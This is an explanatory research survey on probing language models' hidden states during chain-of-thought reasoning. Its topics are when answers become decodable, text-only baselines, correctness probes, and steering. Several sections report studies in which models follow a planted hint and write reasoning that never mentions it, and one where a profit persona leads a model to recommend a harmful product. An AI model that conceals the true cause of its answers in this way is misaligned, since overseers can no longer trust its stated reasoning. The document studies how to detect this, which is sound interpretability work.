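The researchers' main task, DecisionDepth, consists of synthetic puzzles. Each candidate answer appears once in the prompt, in the same role and at a random place, so surface features don't reveal which one is right. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the puzzles with written reasoning. The researchers kept only the correct traces. In each, they used the first mention of a wrong candidate that came before any mention of the right one.

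The probe compares the hidden state $x$ with a vector $a_k$ for each candidate $k$, which comes from the same layer of the same model:

$$s_k = (Ux)^\top (V a_k)$$

The matrices $U$ and $V$ each compress their input to four numbers, and the probe picks the candidate with the highest score.

The two targets need different baselines. With $K$ candidates, a guess at the final answer is right $1/K$ of the time. The next mention is always a wrong candidate here, so a probe that had only learned to avoid the right one would score $1/(K-1)$. The emission gap subtracts each baseline from the matching accuracy:

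$$\Delta = \Big[\text{Acc}(M) - \mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac{1}{K-1}\big]\Big] - \Big[\text{Acc}(F) - \mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac{1}{K}\big]\Big]$$

Here $M$ is the next mention, $F$ is the final answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over puzzles. For Qwen3.5-4B:

$$\Delta = (0.966 - 0.234) - (0.221 - 0.186) \approx 0.70$$

In the table, the baselines are in brackets. Each figure is a median over three training runs, so the gap can differ slightly from the gap calculated from the other columns.

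| Model and task | Traces | Next mention | Final answer | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 57.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Logical Deduction | 379 | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) | 51.1 |

The result on Logical Deduction, a public task about putting objects in order, is weaker evidence because only 61 traces mentioned a wrong candidate before the right one. The researchers had set a minimum of 150, so they instead used a larger set that includes mentions after the answer has appeared.

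On DecisionDepth, the probes for the final answer did slightly better than guessing, but this need not reflect any information about the answer. At these positions, the next name mentioned is never the final answer, so a probe could beat chance by detecting that name and guessing among the other $K-1$. It would be right $1/(K-1)$ of the time, or 23.4% for Qwen and 24.4% for Llama, and the measured accuracies are just below those figures.

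The high accuracy for the next mention is unsurprising at the last layer, where the model uses the hidden state to predict the next token. But the gap between the next mention and the final answer was almost as large at layer 20 of Qwen3.5-4B's 32 layers, where the probe identified the next mention 90.6% of the time and the final answer 21.2% of the time. At layer 16, neither was decodable. Probing a middle layer therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

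The experiment shows that a hidden state can strongly favour a candidate the model won't choose, but not that earlier answer probes were misled in this way. Han and colleagues trained a separate probe for each target, and didn't test how often an ordinary answer probe, trained on whole traces, outputs the name the model is about to write rather than the one it will choose. They acknowledge that this explanation of other studies' results is untested.

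An early decision is also unlikely in DecisionDepth. Llama's accuracy was at chance when it had to answer without reasoning, and a probe on Qwen's hidden state at the end of the prompt found no sign of the answer. So the models had probably not worked out the answer yet when they mentioned their first wrong candidate.

### Planting an answer for the probe to find

The probe for the final answer might have scored low because it was too weak to detect an answer that was there. To check, Han and colleagues added the correct candidate's vector to each hidden state at several strengths and trained the probe again:

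| Strength of the planted answer | Qwen3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 24.0% |
| 0.03 | 24.9% | 21.7% |
| 0.1 | 31.7% | 28.9% |
| 1 | 97.5% | 86.7% |

The probe decoded a full-strength planted answer about as easily as it decoded the natural signal for the next mention. The natural signal for the final answer was weaker than that of an answer planted at a tenth of full strength. So the probe can detect an answer, at least when it lies along the planted direction. The model might encode its answer along a different one, which this test doesn't cover.

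"Not detected" also doesn't rule out a small effect. The researchers required an accuracy three standard errors above guessing. With 353 traces and a baseline of 18.6%, one standard error is about 2.1 percentage points, so anything below about 24.8% counts as undetected. On a larger set of 883 traces, which included mentions after the answer had appeared, an accuracy of 23.2% was enough to pass.

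### A setting where the final answer dominates

The order reversed when Han and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B, a model with a built-in reasoning mode, on exam questions from MMLU. This time they used an attention probe over the whole trace so far, like the one Boppana and colleagues used. One probe predicted the model's final letter, and the other predicted the first option letter in the next 64 tokens. They tested both at every position where the two letters differed, and kept traces with wrong answers.

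They report each probe's lift, which is its accuracy minus the accuracy of always choosing the most common letter. Over 467 questions:

| Layer | Lift, next mention | Lift, final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 23.0 points | 62.8 points |
| 31 | 17.3 points | 57.6 points |

Both targets were decodable, but the final answer was much more so, by 39.8 points at layer 22 (interval 33.6 to 45.9).

Several follow-up checks make it hard to dismiss the final-answer reading as a by-product of the text:

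- Before the model had referred to any option letter, the lift for the final answer was already 40.2 points.
- In 242 questions with positions on both sides of the final letter's first mention, accuracy was 73.1% before the mention and 90.0% after it.
- Copying the most recently mentioned letter gave a lift of only 17.5 points for the final answer.

The researchers thought of these checks after seeing the main result, but they had fixed the rules for the main comparison before generating the data. Two earlier attempts at the same follow-up had failed. In one, Llama-3.1-8B went through the options from A to D and then stated its conclusion without a letter, so the next letter it mentioned simply followed alphabetical order and was no evidence of a choice.

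The lifts don't measure how much information the hidden states contain about each target. The final answer is the same at every position in a trace, while the next mention keeps changing, which alone makes it harder to predict. As a fraction of the possible improvement over its baseline, the lift was still larger for the final answer (0.868) than for the next mention (0.324).

Even this strong reading doesn't show when the model decided. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* notes that an answer can be decodable before the model would give it, and that later computation may overturn it. The paper recommends comparing the probe with the model's own forced answers and checking whether those answers persist.

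### What could explain the reversal

Almost everything changed between the two experiments:

| | DecisionDepth | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3.5-4B, Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| Reasoning mode | Off; the prompt asks for written reasoning | On |
| Traces | Correct only | Correct and incorrect |
| Candidates | Specific to each puzzle | Letters A to D |
| Next mention | The very next word | Within the next 64 tokens |
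| Positions | One per trace | All where the two targets differ |
| Probe | Uses one hidden state | Uses all hidden states so far |

The change in the maximum distance to the next mention probably matters a lot. In the DecisionDepth traces, the final answer could not be decoded even 16 tokens before the model wrote it. If the signal for a coming word always fades over so short a distance, a letter 50 tokens away will be hard to predict.

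The attention probe may also be better suited to predicting the final answer than the next mention. It weights tokens by their content, so it can find the places in a long trace where the answer is clearest. Predicting the next mention mostly requires the latest tokens, which the probe can pick out only if the hidden states encode how recent each token is.

Han and colleagues tried to isolate the cause by running Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B on both tasks with the MMLU procedure. On DecisionDepth, the probes for the next mention didn't train properly with either model. For Qwen3.5-4B, training error fell for only 2 of 12 probes. For Qwen3-8B, one probe at each layer ended with a higher error than it started with. They had decided in advance not to compute results in such cases, so they have no DecisionDepth figures to compare with MMLU.

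Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU gave a result only under rules written after the original training checks had failed. The final answer was again easier to decode, by 35.6 points at layer 19. At layer 27, one of the three final-answer probes failed to train, so the average there means little. On 415 questions in both models' tests, the difference between the targets was almost the same for the two models at their earlier layers.

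If that result holds up, the choice of model alone doesn't explain the reversal, because the two experiments got opposite results with Qwen3.5-4B. The task, positions, probe and reasoning mode are still possible causes.

### Changing the next mention

Han and colleagues also changed hidden states on DecisionDepth to test whether the signal for the next mention affects the decision. In their first attempt, they shifted layer-20 states toward a different candidate along the direction the probe was most sensitive to. As a check, they applied the same shift where the model states its answer, which should have changed the answer if the method worked. It changed none of the 400 answers. They had decided beforehand that failing this check would make the experiment uninterpretable.

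They then tried activation patching. Where the model was about to mention candidate B, they replaced the layer-20 state with one from the same trace that came just before a mention of candidate C. The model then mentioned C 70.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. When the replacement came from just before another mention of B, the model still mentioned B 98.2% of the time. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of patched traces, compared with 0.3% of unpatched traces.

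The researchers draw no causal conclusion, and there are good reasons not to infer that the next mention and the decision are separate inside the model. The state just before a word has to contain what later layers need to produce that word, so copying it was almost bound to change the mention. The test was also exploratory, and the researchers didn't decide beforehand how small an effect on the answer would count as no effect. Finally, the patch altered one position, so the model could still use the rest of the puzzle to recover from an odd mention.

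### Answers from the question itself

A probe might predict the final answer correctly without detecting either a decision or an upcoming word. It might work out the answer itself from the content encoded in the hidden states, or it might rely on simpler regularities, such as the model's bias toward one option letter or a tendency to call any sentence with unusual wording implausible.

Questions the model gets wrong help test the first possibility. A probe that solved the question itself would output the correct answer, not the model's. On 102 MMLU questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the final-answer probe gave the model's letter 79.8% of the time and the correct letter 11.5% of the time.

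Cox and colleagues' results pass a similar test. Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered only 67.2% of their anachronism questions correctly, yet the probe predicted the model's answers with an AUC of 0.988. Even a probe that identified every correct answer couldn't have scored that high, unless many of the model's errors were replies without a readable answer.

Neither result rules out surface cues, because the same misleading wording could affect both the model's answer and the probe's prediction. Cox and colleagues randomised the order of the options, which controls for a preference for a letter but not for the influence of the wording. They think their probes detect general concepts, such as implausibility, that determine the answer in context, rather than a feature meaning "my answer is A". They consider it reasonable to call such a concept a pre-committed answer, but it could also be a property of the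 question that the model encodes while processing it and may or may not use to choose an answer.

A text-only baseline would show how much of the probe's accuracy the wording can explain. The researcher trains a classifier on the question and the trace up to the same point, with the same labels and split by question, and compares its accuracy with the probe's. A second classifier trained only on the question would show how much the trace adds. Both classifiers should be as strong as possible, since a probe can easily beat a weak one.

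No such comparison can show that the hidden states contain information that the text lacks. For a given model, the text so far fixes the hidden states, so they can't contain more information about the final answer $F$ than the text does:

$$I(F;\, x_t^{l}) \le I(F;\, \text{text up to } t)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A text classifier as capable as the model could in principle match any probe by repeating the model's computation. A probe that beats a simple text classifier therefore shows that the model has done some of the computation needed to reach the answer, making the answer easier to extract from the residual stream than from the text.

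The main studies of early answers mostly lack a text-only baseline trained on the task. Boppana and colleagues used a text monitor, but it is no substitute because it was not trained on the task. Neither Cox and colleagues nor Scalena and colleagues reports a text-only classifier in their main text. The omission matters for Scalena and colleagues because phrases such as "so the answer is" could reveal that a guess is final. Han and colleagues' rule of copying the last letter is a useful check on text, but a fixed rule is much weaker than a trained classifier.

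Text-only baselines are more common in studies with other targets, and the results vary:

- *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) trained probes and word-count classifiers to identify the type of reasoning in a stretch of a trace. The probes did better overall in all three models. For decomposition, where a model splits a problem into parts, stock phrases gave the text classifier a slight edge on one measure.
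- *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) used Qwen3-8B's hidden states to predict whether a file was locked after a series of commands. The probes averaged 79% and a classifier based on word frequencies 77%, a difference that could be chance. A program that replayed the commands was always right.
- *Structured but Silent* (2026) predicted what capabilities a request called for, and included 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for the stronger text classifiers.

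In the file experiment, a probe performed well but not noticeably better than word counts, so a probe that performs well on reasoning traces may also be picking up only on wording. For a more demanding test, researchers could rewrite exam questions so that the surface cues point to the wrong option, then check whether an answer probe's predictions match those cues or the model's answer.

Another way to remove the influence of a question's content is to compare several traces of the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this for probes that predict whether an answer will be correct. Across questions, hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to an estimate of the question's difficulty. But they could still help separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question, which difficulty can't do. The wording of the traces may still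 differ, so this method doesn't replace a text-only baseline.

### What a failed probe shows

A probe may fail because the hidden states lack the information, but there are other possible causes. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* notes that a linear probe will also fail if the information is present in a form it can't extract. The answer may be spread over several tokens, as the gap between single-token and attention probes on DeepSeek-R1 suggests. The probe's training may also have gone wrong, as it did in Han and colleagues' matched comparison. Their simpler probe had decoded the next mention on DecisionDepth almost perfectly, so the failed training doesn't show that the hidden states contain nothing about coming mentions.

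The first check is whether the probe learned anything from its training data. If it didn't, its test accuracy isn't evidence about the model. If it fits the training data but fails on new questions, it may have memorised the training examples. Han and colleagues saw this pattern when they tried larger probes on hidden states from before the reasoning. Training accuracy rose from 30.0% to 95.9% as the probes grew, while accuracy on new puzzles stayed between 15.7% and 19.3%, around the guessing rate. The probes are therefore less likely to have failed for lack of capacity, though they could all still miss information encoded in an unusual way.

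A planted signal helps only if the probe can find it at a realistic strength. On Logical Deduction, the probe found a full-strength planted answer 87.9% of the time, but at a tenth of that strength it did no better than guessing. Low accuracy for the final answer is therefore much less informative on Logical Deduction than on DecisionDepth. The same problem arises outside language models' traces in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), where a planted signal became reliably detectable only when it was about 7.7 times as strong as the one measured in the real data. The paper makes no claim about weaker signals.

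Han and colleagues checked whether their probe could find a planted answer before using it to look for early answers to MMLU questions at the end of the prompt. In the first version it couldn't, so they recorded the test as uninformative. After a redesign, the probe found an answer planted at a tenth of full strength 88.2% of the time. On the unaltered hidden states it scored 26.6%, against 25% for guessing. That is a reasonable null result for one position, one layer and one way of encoding the answer. It doesn't contradict Boppana and colleagues, who used a different probe to decode answers from a far larger model, DeepSeek-R1, before the reasoning began.

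A planted vector is artificial, so it also helps to test the method on a model known to have the property. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests whether models can report on their own computation, ran its whole procedure on a model trained to make such reports. A comparable check for answer probes would be to train a model to choose an option before it reasons and to keep that choice out of its text. If a probe couldn't find the choice in that model, its failure to find one in an ordinary model would be weak evidence that the ordinary model hadn't made one.

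## Probing for hints, errors and uncertainty that the text leaves out

We can know when a model settled on an answer without knowing why it chose that answer. In the earlier example, a stray tag marked C as the correct option. Suppose that this time the model works through the problem, reaches a point where two assumptions look equally defensible, picks the one that leads to C because of the tag, and finishes the calculation. An answer probe would find nothing until late in the trace, and corrupting a step would change the answer, so the reasoning would pass both tests even though the trace never mentions the tag.

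To detect this with a probe, researchers need labels for the tag's influence. The trace leaves that influence out, so they have to get the labels by running the model again without the tag and checking whether the answer changes.

### Hints that change the answer

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) built such labels for three small open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The models answered multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks covering exam subjects, algebra, school science and everyday knowledge. Each model answered every question without a hint, and then again with a hint pointing to each option in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, an XML tag marking that option as correct, or an earlier reply, attributed to the model, that gave that option as the answer.

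They sorted the responses by comparing the two runs. For a question that the model answers with A when there is no hint, the classes look like this:

| Class | Option the hint points to | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | B | B |
| Aligned | A | A |
| Resistant | B | A |

The models seldom switched to an option other than the hinted one. The earlier-reply hint produced the largest number of motivated answers, and the XML-tag hint produced the fewest. Models resisted hints most often on algebra.

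Text-only hint tests like Young's check whether the trace mentions the hint's influence. Mirtaheri and Belkin wanted to study traces that don't, so they dropped those containing the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". A language model's annotations of a sample suggested that this removed nearly all the traces that mentioned a hint. They didn't filter traces for the earlier-reply hint, so some of those may mention it.

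Their main probe, called a Recursive Feature Machine, is more flexible than a linear one. It makes predictions for a new hidden state $x$ from its similarity to each training example $x'$:

$$K(x,x') = \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{L}\sqrt{(x-x')^\top M\,(x-x')}\Big)$$

Here $L$ is a constant that sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the matrix $M$ determines which directions count toward that distance. Training starts with some $M$, then fits the predictions and gives more weight to the directions along which they change most, repeating these two steps ten times. The probe beat a linear one in most comparisons, but the linear probe did better for Llama at the end of the trace.

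The probe's task at the last token of the trace was to separate motivated from aligned answers. Resistant answers are easy to spot because they don't match the hint. The text monitor, GPT-5-nano, read the hinted prompt, the trace, the answer and a description of the hint, then scored how likely the model was to have answered differently without the hint. The probe's AUC was well above the monitor's for Qwen and Gemma, and a little above it for Llama. A probe on the hidden state just before the trace began did about as well as the monitor did with the whole trace. This early probe's AUC was between 0.65 and 0.82 for separating motivated cases from both aligned and resistant ones.

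As in Boppana and colleagues' comparison, only the probe was trained on labelled examples. Here those examples came from the same benchmark and used the same type of hint, so some of the probe's advantage may come from that training and not from access to the hidden states.

### Presence or influence?

A probe can easily detect that a prompt contains a hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained another set of probes, applied at the end of the trace, to identify which option was hinted. These were more than 86% accurate for Qwen and Gemma in every setting, and accuracy was high even when the model had not chosen the hinted option.

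They also followed this reading through the trace. When Qwen answered exam questions that came with an expert's opinion, a layer-20 probe's accuracy at identifying the hinted option was 99% at the start, fell to nearly the 25% expected by chance in the middle, and recovered to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model re-engages with the hint as it approaches its answer. That may be right, but a model about to write an option letter might bring together information about all the letters that stood out earlier, whether or not it uses that information. The dip also doesn't mean that the model had lost access to the hint, since attention can retrieve it from the prompt at any token.

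A probe can't distinguish motivated from aligned answers just by detecting a hint, because every example contains a hint and every answer matches it. But the two classes differ in other ways that a probe could use.

Correctness could help a probe separate motivated answers from aligned ones. Suppose a model gets 80% of four-option questions right without a hint, and hints toward any other option sway it equally often. Its aligned answers are then right 80% of the time. Its motivated answers are right only about 7% of the time, because a hint can move the model to the correct answer only on the 20% of questions it got wrong, and only one of the three possible hints on those questions does so. A probe that detected only correctness would separate the two classes with an AUC of about 0.87.

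Question difficulty is another problem. Nearly every question yields an aligned case, but only those where the model can be swayed yield motivated cases. A probe that detected the model's uncertainty about the question would therefore have an advantage in telling the two apart, even before the reasoning began.

Researchers could control for difficulty by comparing motivated and aligned answers to the same question, and for correctness by keeping only hints that point to wrong options. They could also compare motivated with resistant answers, since the hint conflicts with the model's original choice in both. Finally, they could replace the hint with an irrelevant sentence to measure how often the answer changes without a hint.

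Even with these controls, the label would miss some influence. In an aligned case, the model would have chosen A without the hint, but when the hint is present it may take A from the hint and make up the reasoning. The two-run comparison would not detect this influence, because the answer is A with or without the hint.

The best test of whether a probe has learned something general would be to train it on one type of hint and test it on another. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a separate probe for each model, benchmark and hint type, and report no such test. Transfer between hint types matters for monitoring because nobody knows in advance what form the hidden influence will take. Mirtaheri and Belkin also leave open which features their probes rely on and whether those features help cause the motivated reasoning.

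### Is the answer right?

A trace can also go wrong without any sign of it in the text. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden states contain information about such errors. Reasoning models often propose an answer, check it and try again, so one trace may contain several intermediate answers. Zhang and colleagues split traces into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had Gemini 2.0 Flash find and grade the answer in each chunk. They then trained a small network to predict whether the answer was correct from the last-layer hidden state at the chunk's last token. In many cases the best network they found was a linear probe.

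They used six open-weight reasoning models on three mathematics benchmarks and one logic benchmark, and described every AUC as above 0.7, though their transfer results list 0.67 for the smaller Llama-based model on logic. The highest AUC, above 0.9, was for a 32-billion-parameter model on competition problems, but that test had only 104 chunks from 25 problems. The probes were fairly well calibrated on the data they were trained for. Moving them to new data hurt calibration more than ranking. A probe trained on logic problems reached an AUC of 0.81 on competition mathematics, but its probabilities were off by 31 percentage points on average.

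Zhang and colleagues also report that a probe can predict correctness before the model has written the intermediate answer. On the MATH benchmark, accuracy peaked at 79% and was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through a chunk. However, about 77% of the intermediate answers in this data were correct, so a probe that always predicted "correct" would score about as well as the best probe. Accuracy is a poor measure here, particularly since the training gave extra weight to the rarer class. The AUC, which doesn't have this problem, also rose as the model got closer to writing the answer, so there is some early signal.

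Zhang and colleagues then stopped traces once the probe was confident in an intermediate answer. With a threshold of 0.85, this saved about 24% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. In a comparison where both methods used a similar number of tokens, stopping with the probe gave 87.4% accuracy, and stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5%. They conclude that the models encode whether their answers are right but don't fully use this information. Some of the same information may be in the text, though. If a model has reached 12 three times by different routes, a reader would also be fairly confident in 12.

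### How difficulty can produce a high score

A correctness probe can score well by detecting only which questions are hard, a weakness that answer probes mostly avoid. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and the model gets 95% of them right, while the other half are hard and it gets 5% right. A probe that detects only whether a question is hard would flag 95% of the wrong traces and 5% of the right ones, for an AUC of 0.95. But given one right and one wrong trace of the same question, it would do no better than chance at telling them apart.

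Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, measured how far the question alone can take a classifier. They probed Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three sets of mathematics problems, balanced so that half the answers were right. As a text baseline they used BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to process the same prompt. The table gives accuracy, where guessing would score 50%:

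| Model and problems | BERT, before reasoning | Probe, before reasoning | Probe, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, algebra (AQuA) | 53.5% | 60.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama, olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 75.9% |
| Llama, Chinese school exams | 66.2% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| Mistral, algebra (AQuA) | 60.1% | 64.7% | 80.2% |
| Mistral, olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% | 75.9% |
| Mistral, Chinese school exams | 65.5% | 67.1% | 71.4% |

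The probe beat BERT every time, but the smallest gaps could be due to chance, with 1,000 test questions per row. BERT can't solve olympiad problems, so its 69% must come from cues about which problems are hard. A stronger text model would probably pick up more of these cues.

Afzal and colleagues noticed that Llama's reasoning did not improve the probe's predictions of success on olympiad problems, and suggest that the model may have encoded key information, perhaps even the answer, from the start. Their forced-answering experiment makes it unlikely that Llama had the answer that early. When they interrupted Llama 30% of the way through olympiad problems, its answer matched its eventual one only 21% of the time, and at 50% of the way only 28%. Yet the probe could predict success at these points with about 75% accuracy. It seems to have detected that Llama was able to solve a problem, which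 doesn't require Llama to have an answer yet.

For comparison, the blog post *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* describes a linear probe that predicts which of two options is correct. A and B were correct equally often, so knowing a question's difficulty wouldn't help predict the label. On 500 questions, the probe on Gemma 3 27B stayed near chance until about the last 40 tokens of traces that averaged 260. It used one token at a time and had few examples, so it may have missed an earlier signal. But the contrast fits the idea that a probe can read a question's difficulty from a model's hidden states well before it can read the answer.

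### "Hidden error awareness"

The abstract of *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* makes the strongest claim about errors, which is that models notice mistakes in their own reasoning while still sounding sure of the result. A linear probe applied at the end of Qwen2.5-3B's traces predicted which answers to mathematics problems were wrong, with an AUC of 0.95. When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the model averaged 4.55 for wrong traces and 4.87 for correct ones.

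The AUC of 0.95 comes from one trace per problem. AUC compares right traces with wrong ones, so every comparison was between two different problems, and difficulty could account for much of the result. On another set of 89 traces, the same kind of probe scored 0.80, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. The claim that the first step contains 98% of the signal comes from comparing that step's AUC of 0.787 with the 0.80, not the 0.95.

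To control for difficulty, the researchers sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and looked at problems with both right and wrong traces. They report the gap between the average probe scores as $d$, measured in standard deviations. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this converts to an AUC:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\big(d/\sqrt{2}\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column below applies this formula to their figures.

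| Model | Problems with both outcomes | $d$ | Approximate AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

An AUC of 0.95 would require a $d$ of about 2.3, so most of the signal disappears when difficulty is held fixed. In the one reasoning model tested, the wrong traces scored slightly better than the right ones, though with so few problems that could be chance. There may well be a real but modest signal about individual traces in some of these models.

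Part of the original score could also come from the probe detecting something obvious, such as whether the trace was cut off before the answer. Twenty training problems were enough for an AUC of 0.956, which suggests that the feature it found was easy to detect. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had the highest AUC, 0.977, but solved only 33% of the problems, about half the rate of the 7-billion-parameter version. A large model doing that badly probably failed for reasons unrelated to its mathematical ability, such as reaching the 512-token limit before it could answer, and a probe on the last token could easily detect an unfinished trace. For Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers found no significant difference in length between right and wrong traces, which is some evidence against this explanation for that model.

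Some errors are visible in the text. In one of the paper's examples, the model calculates that 52 cows give 260 litres of milk a day, then multiplies by 30 to get the total for a week. The probe flagged the trace, and the researchers say that no surface cue distinguishes it from a correct one. But anyone who checks the working would see the mistake. Their text classifier couldn't have detected it because it used word frequencies.

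The researchers call the signal "diagnostic, not causal" because four attempts to use it failed to fix the errors. One of these didn't intervene on the model at all. They sampled 12 traces per problem and kept the one with the lowest error score:

| Model | Random choice | Probe's choice | Majority vote | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56% | 62% | 75% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 70% | 75% | 91% |

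This tests whether the probe can tell apart traces of the same problem. It mostly couldn't, as one would expect if it relies on problem difficulty. In another attempt, asking the model to revise its answers helped little even when a perfect detector chose which ones to revise, so the obstacle there was the model's limited ability to fix its errors.

The other two attempts altered hidden states. Subtracting the probe's direction during generation changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 points. Mixing in equal parts of a hidden state from a correct trace made Qwen2.5-3B's output incoherent and reduced its accuracy to zero, so that result can't show whether the error signal matters. Removing the error direction raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 33% to 47% in one test, but those percentages would fit a sample of 15 problems, in which case the gain is two problems. It would be fairer to describe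 the error signal as "not shown to be causal" than as "not causal".

### A persona that favours profit

When experimenters plant a hint, they know which cause the trace omits. In *Faithful to the Persona, Unfaithful to the Decision*, Petrova and Burden studied a less artificial case, in which a system prompt instructs the model to maximise profit and the model recommends a harmful product. In the trace, the model weighs safety against profit before making the recommendation. Prolific's *Publications* page dates the study to May 2026 and lists the full paper as forthcoming. The published summary doesn't give sample sizes or experimental details.

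Petrova and Burden report that a "persona axis", a direction in the residual stream at layer 19 of 48 in Gemma 3 12B, carries the decision. They constructed it in three independent ways with the same result, and found the same mechanism in four other models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. By their account, the trace expresses the values that the prompt gave the model and does little to redirect the decision, so the model isn't being deceptive when it appears to deliberate.

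But swapping the content of the trace moved the outcome about two-thirds as much as swapping the system prompt did, which suggests that the trace does more than describe a decision made elsewhere. The swapped text may have carried the persona, since a trace written under a different prompt would also favour different values. If so, the persona affects the outcome partly through the written reasoning, and both explanations can be true.

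The failure also differs from an unmentioned hint because the trace does mention profit, the factor that drove the answer. But it may misrepresent how much weight profit had and whether safety could ever have changed the decision. A label for "mentions profit" would miss this. To measure it, researchers would need to vary the strength of the profit instruction and compare the effect on the decision with the importance the text gives to profit.

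It's also unclear how far a direction like this represents a persona rather than a preference, since a prompt about profit changes both how the model presents itself and what it favours. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) ask whether each persona has its own machinery for preferences or whether personas share it. They trained linear probes on two larger models to predict which of two tasks the model would choose, and report finding a genuine preference vector. If personas do share this machinery, Petrova and Burden's axis could reflect a general preference signal that the prompt pushes toward profit.

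### Paths the model didn't take

Even a faithful trace omits the other traces that the model could have written. If the model randomly samples one word over another and that choice changes its answer, the finished text doesn't show how close it came to giving the other answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) measured this by tracking how the probabilities of different final answers change with each new token. In GPT-3.5, a single token sometimes raised the model's confidence in an answer from low to high.

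Such measurements require many samples at every token, so a probe that could estimate the result from one run would be useful. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (2025), Zur, Geiger and colleagues sampled continuations to estimate the distribution of final answers at different points in a trace, then trained linear probes to predict that distribution from hidden states. They also steered the model by adding the difference between average hidden states. The model's uncertainty at a token correlated clearly with how easily they could steer it there, which would make sense if steering works best while several answers are still possible.

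These probes may also be detecting difficulty, because a hard question leaves a model uncertain at most tokens. Researchers can control for this by comparing tokens within a single trace, where the question stays the same. If a probe follows the rise and fall of uncertainty from one token to the next, difficulty can't explain it. Position in the trace still could explain it, since uncertainty tends to fall toward the end.

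*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) extends the approach from answers to behaviors. Resampling after every step shows where a model converges on a behavior, and hidden states at intermediate steps predict how likely each future behavior is. The features that encode these probabilities differ from the ones researchers usually use for steering, so a direction that predicts a behavior well may be the wrong one for changing it.

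A single measure of uncertainty also doesn't show its source. A model may be uncertain because the question is ambiguous or because it lacks a fact, and a developer would want to respond differently in each case. *U-Space* (2026) separates uncertainty into four categories, including ambiguity. The paper acknowledges that reading these categories token by token doesn't establish that they influence what the model writes. Adding the ambiguity direction during reasoning lowered the model's confidence in the targeted part of the trace.

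How confident a model sounds is separate from the confidence represented in its hidden states, and *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares their effects. The researchers replaced the sentence in which a model proposes an answer with one of three confident or three hedged versions. This modestly affected whether the model committed to the answer, about as much as steering its internal confidence at moderate strength, or slightly less. A hedge in the text can therefore influence what the model does next, as well as report uncertainty.

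## Changing hidden states to test whether the model uses them

To find out whether a model uses what a probe detects, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes. They mostly do this by steering, which adds a vector to hidden states, or by activation patching, which swaps in a state from another run.

### How hard to push

To steer a model between "yes" and "no", researchers usually take the difference-of-means direction $w$, the average "yes" state minus the average "no" state. They then add a multiple of it to the hidden states at the same layer while the model answers new questions:

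$$\tilde{x}_t^{l} = x_t^{l} + \alpha\, w$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and its sign sets which answer the push favours.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the "yes" states average $(2,1)$ and the "no" states average $(0,1)$, so $w$ is $(2,0)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the average "no" state moves to the average "yes" state. With $\alpha = 8$, it moves to $(16,1)$, far outside the range of states that the model produces on its own. Most models rescale a hidden state before each part of a layer uses it. Rescaled to length 1, $(2,1)$ becomes about $(0.89, 0.45)$, but $(16,1)$ becomes about $(1.00, 0.06)$, almost erasing whatever the second number encodes. A large $\alpha$ can therefore damage the model's reasoning in general. On a two-option question, a model reduced to guessing would change about half its answers.

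The usual control is to add a random vector of the same length, which shows how much damage any change of that size does. The tested direction can fairly easily have a larger effect than this control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to any particular direction the model uses. A direction taken from an unrelated task is a harder test, because the model uses it for something.

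Activation patching inserts a state that the model really produced:

$$x_{t,\,\text{target}}^{l} \leftarrow x_{s,\,\text{source}}^{l}$$

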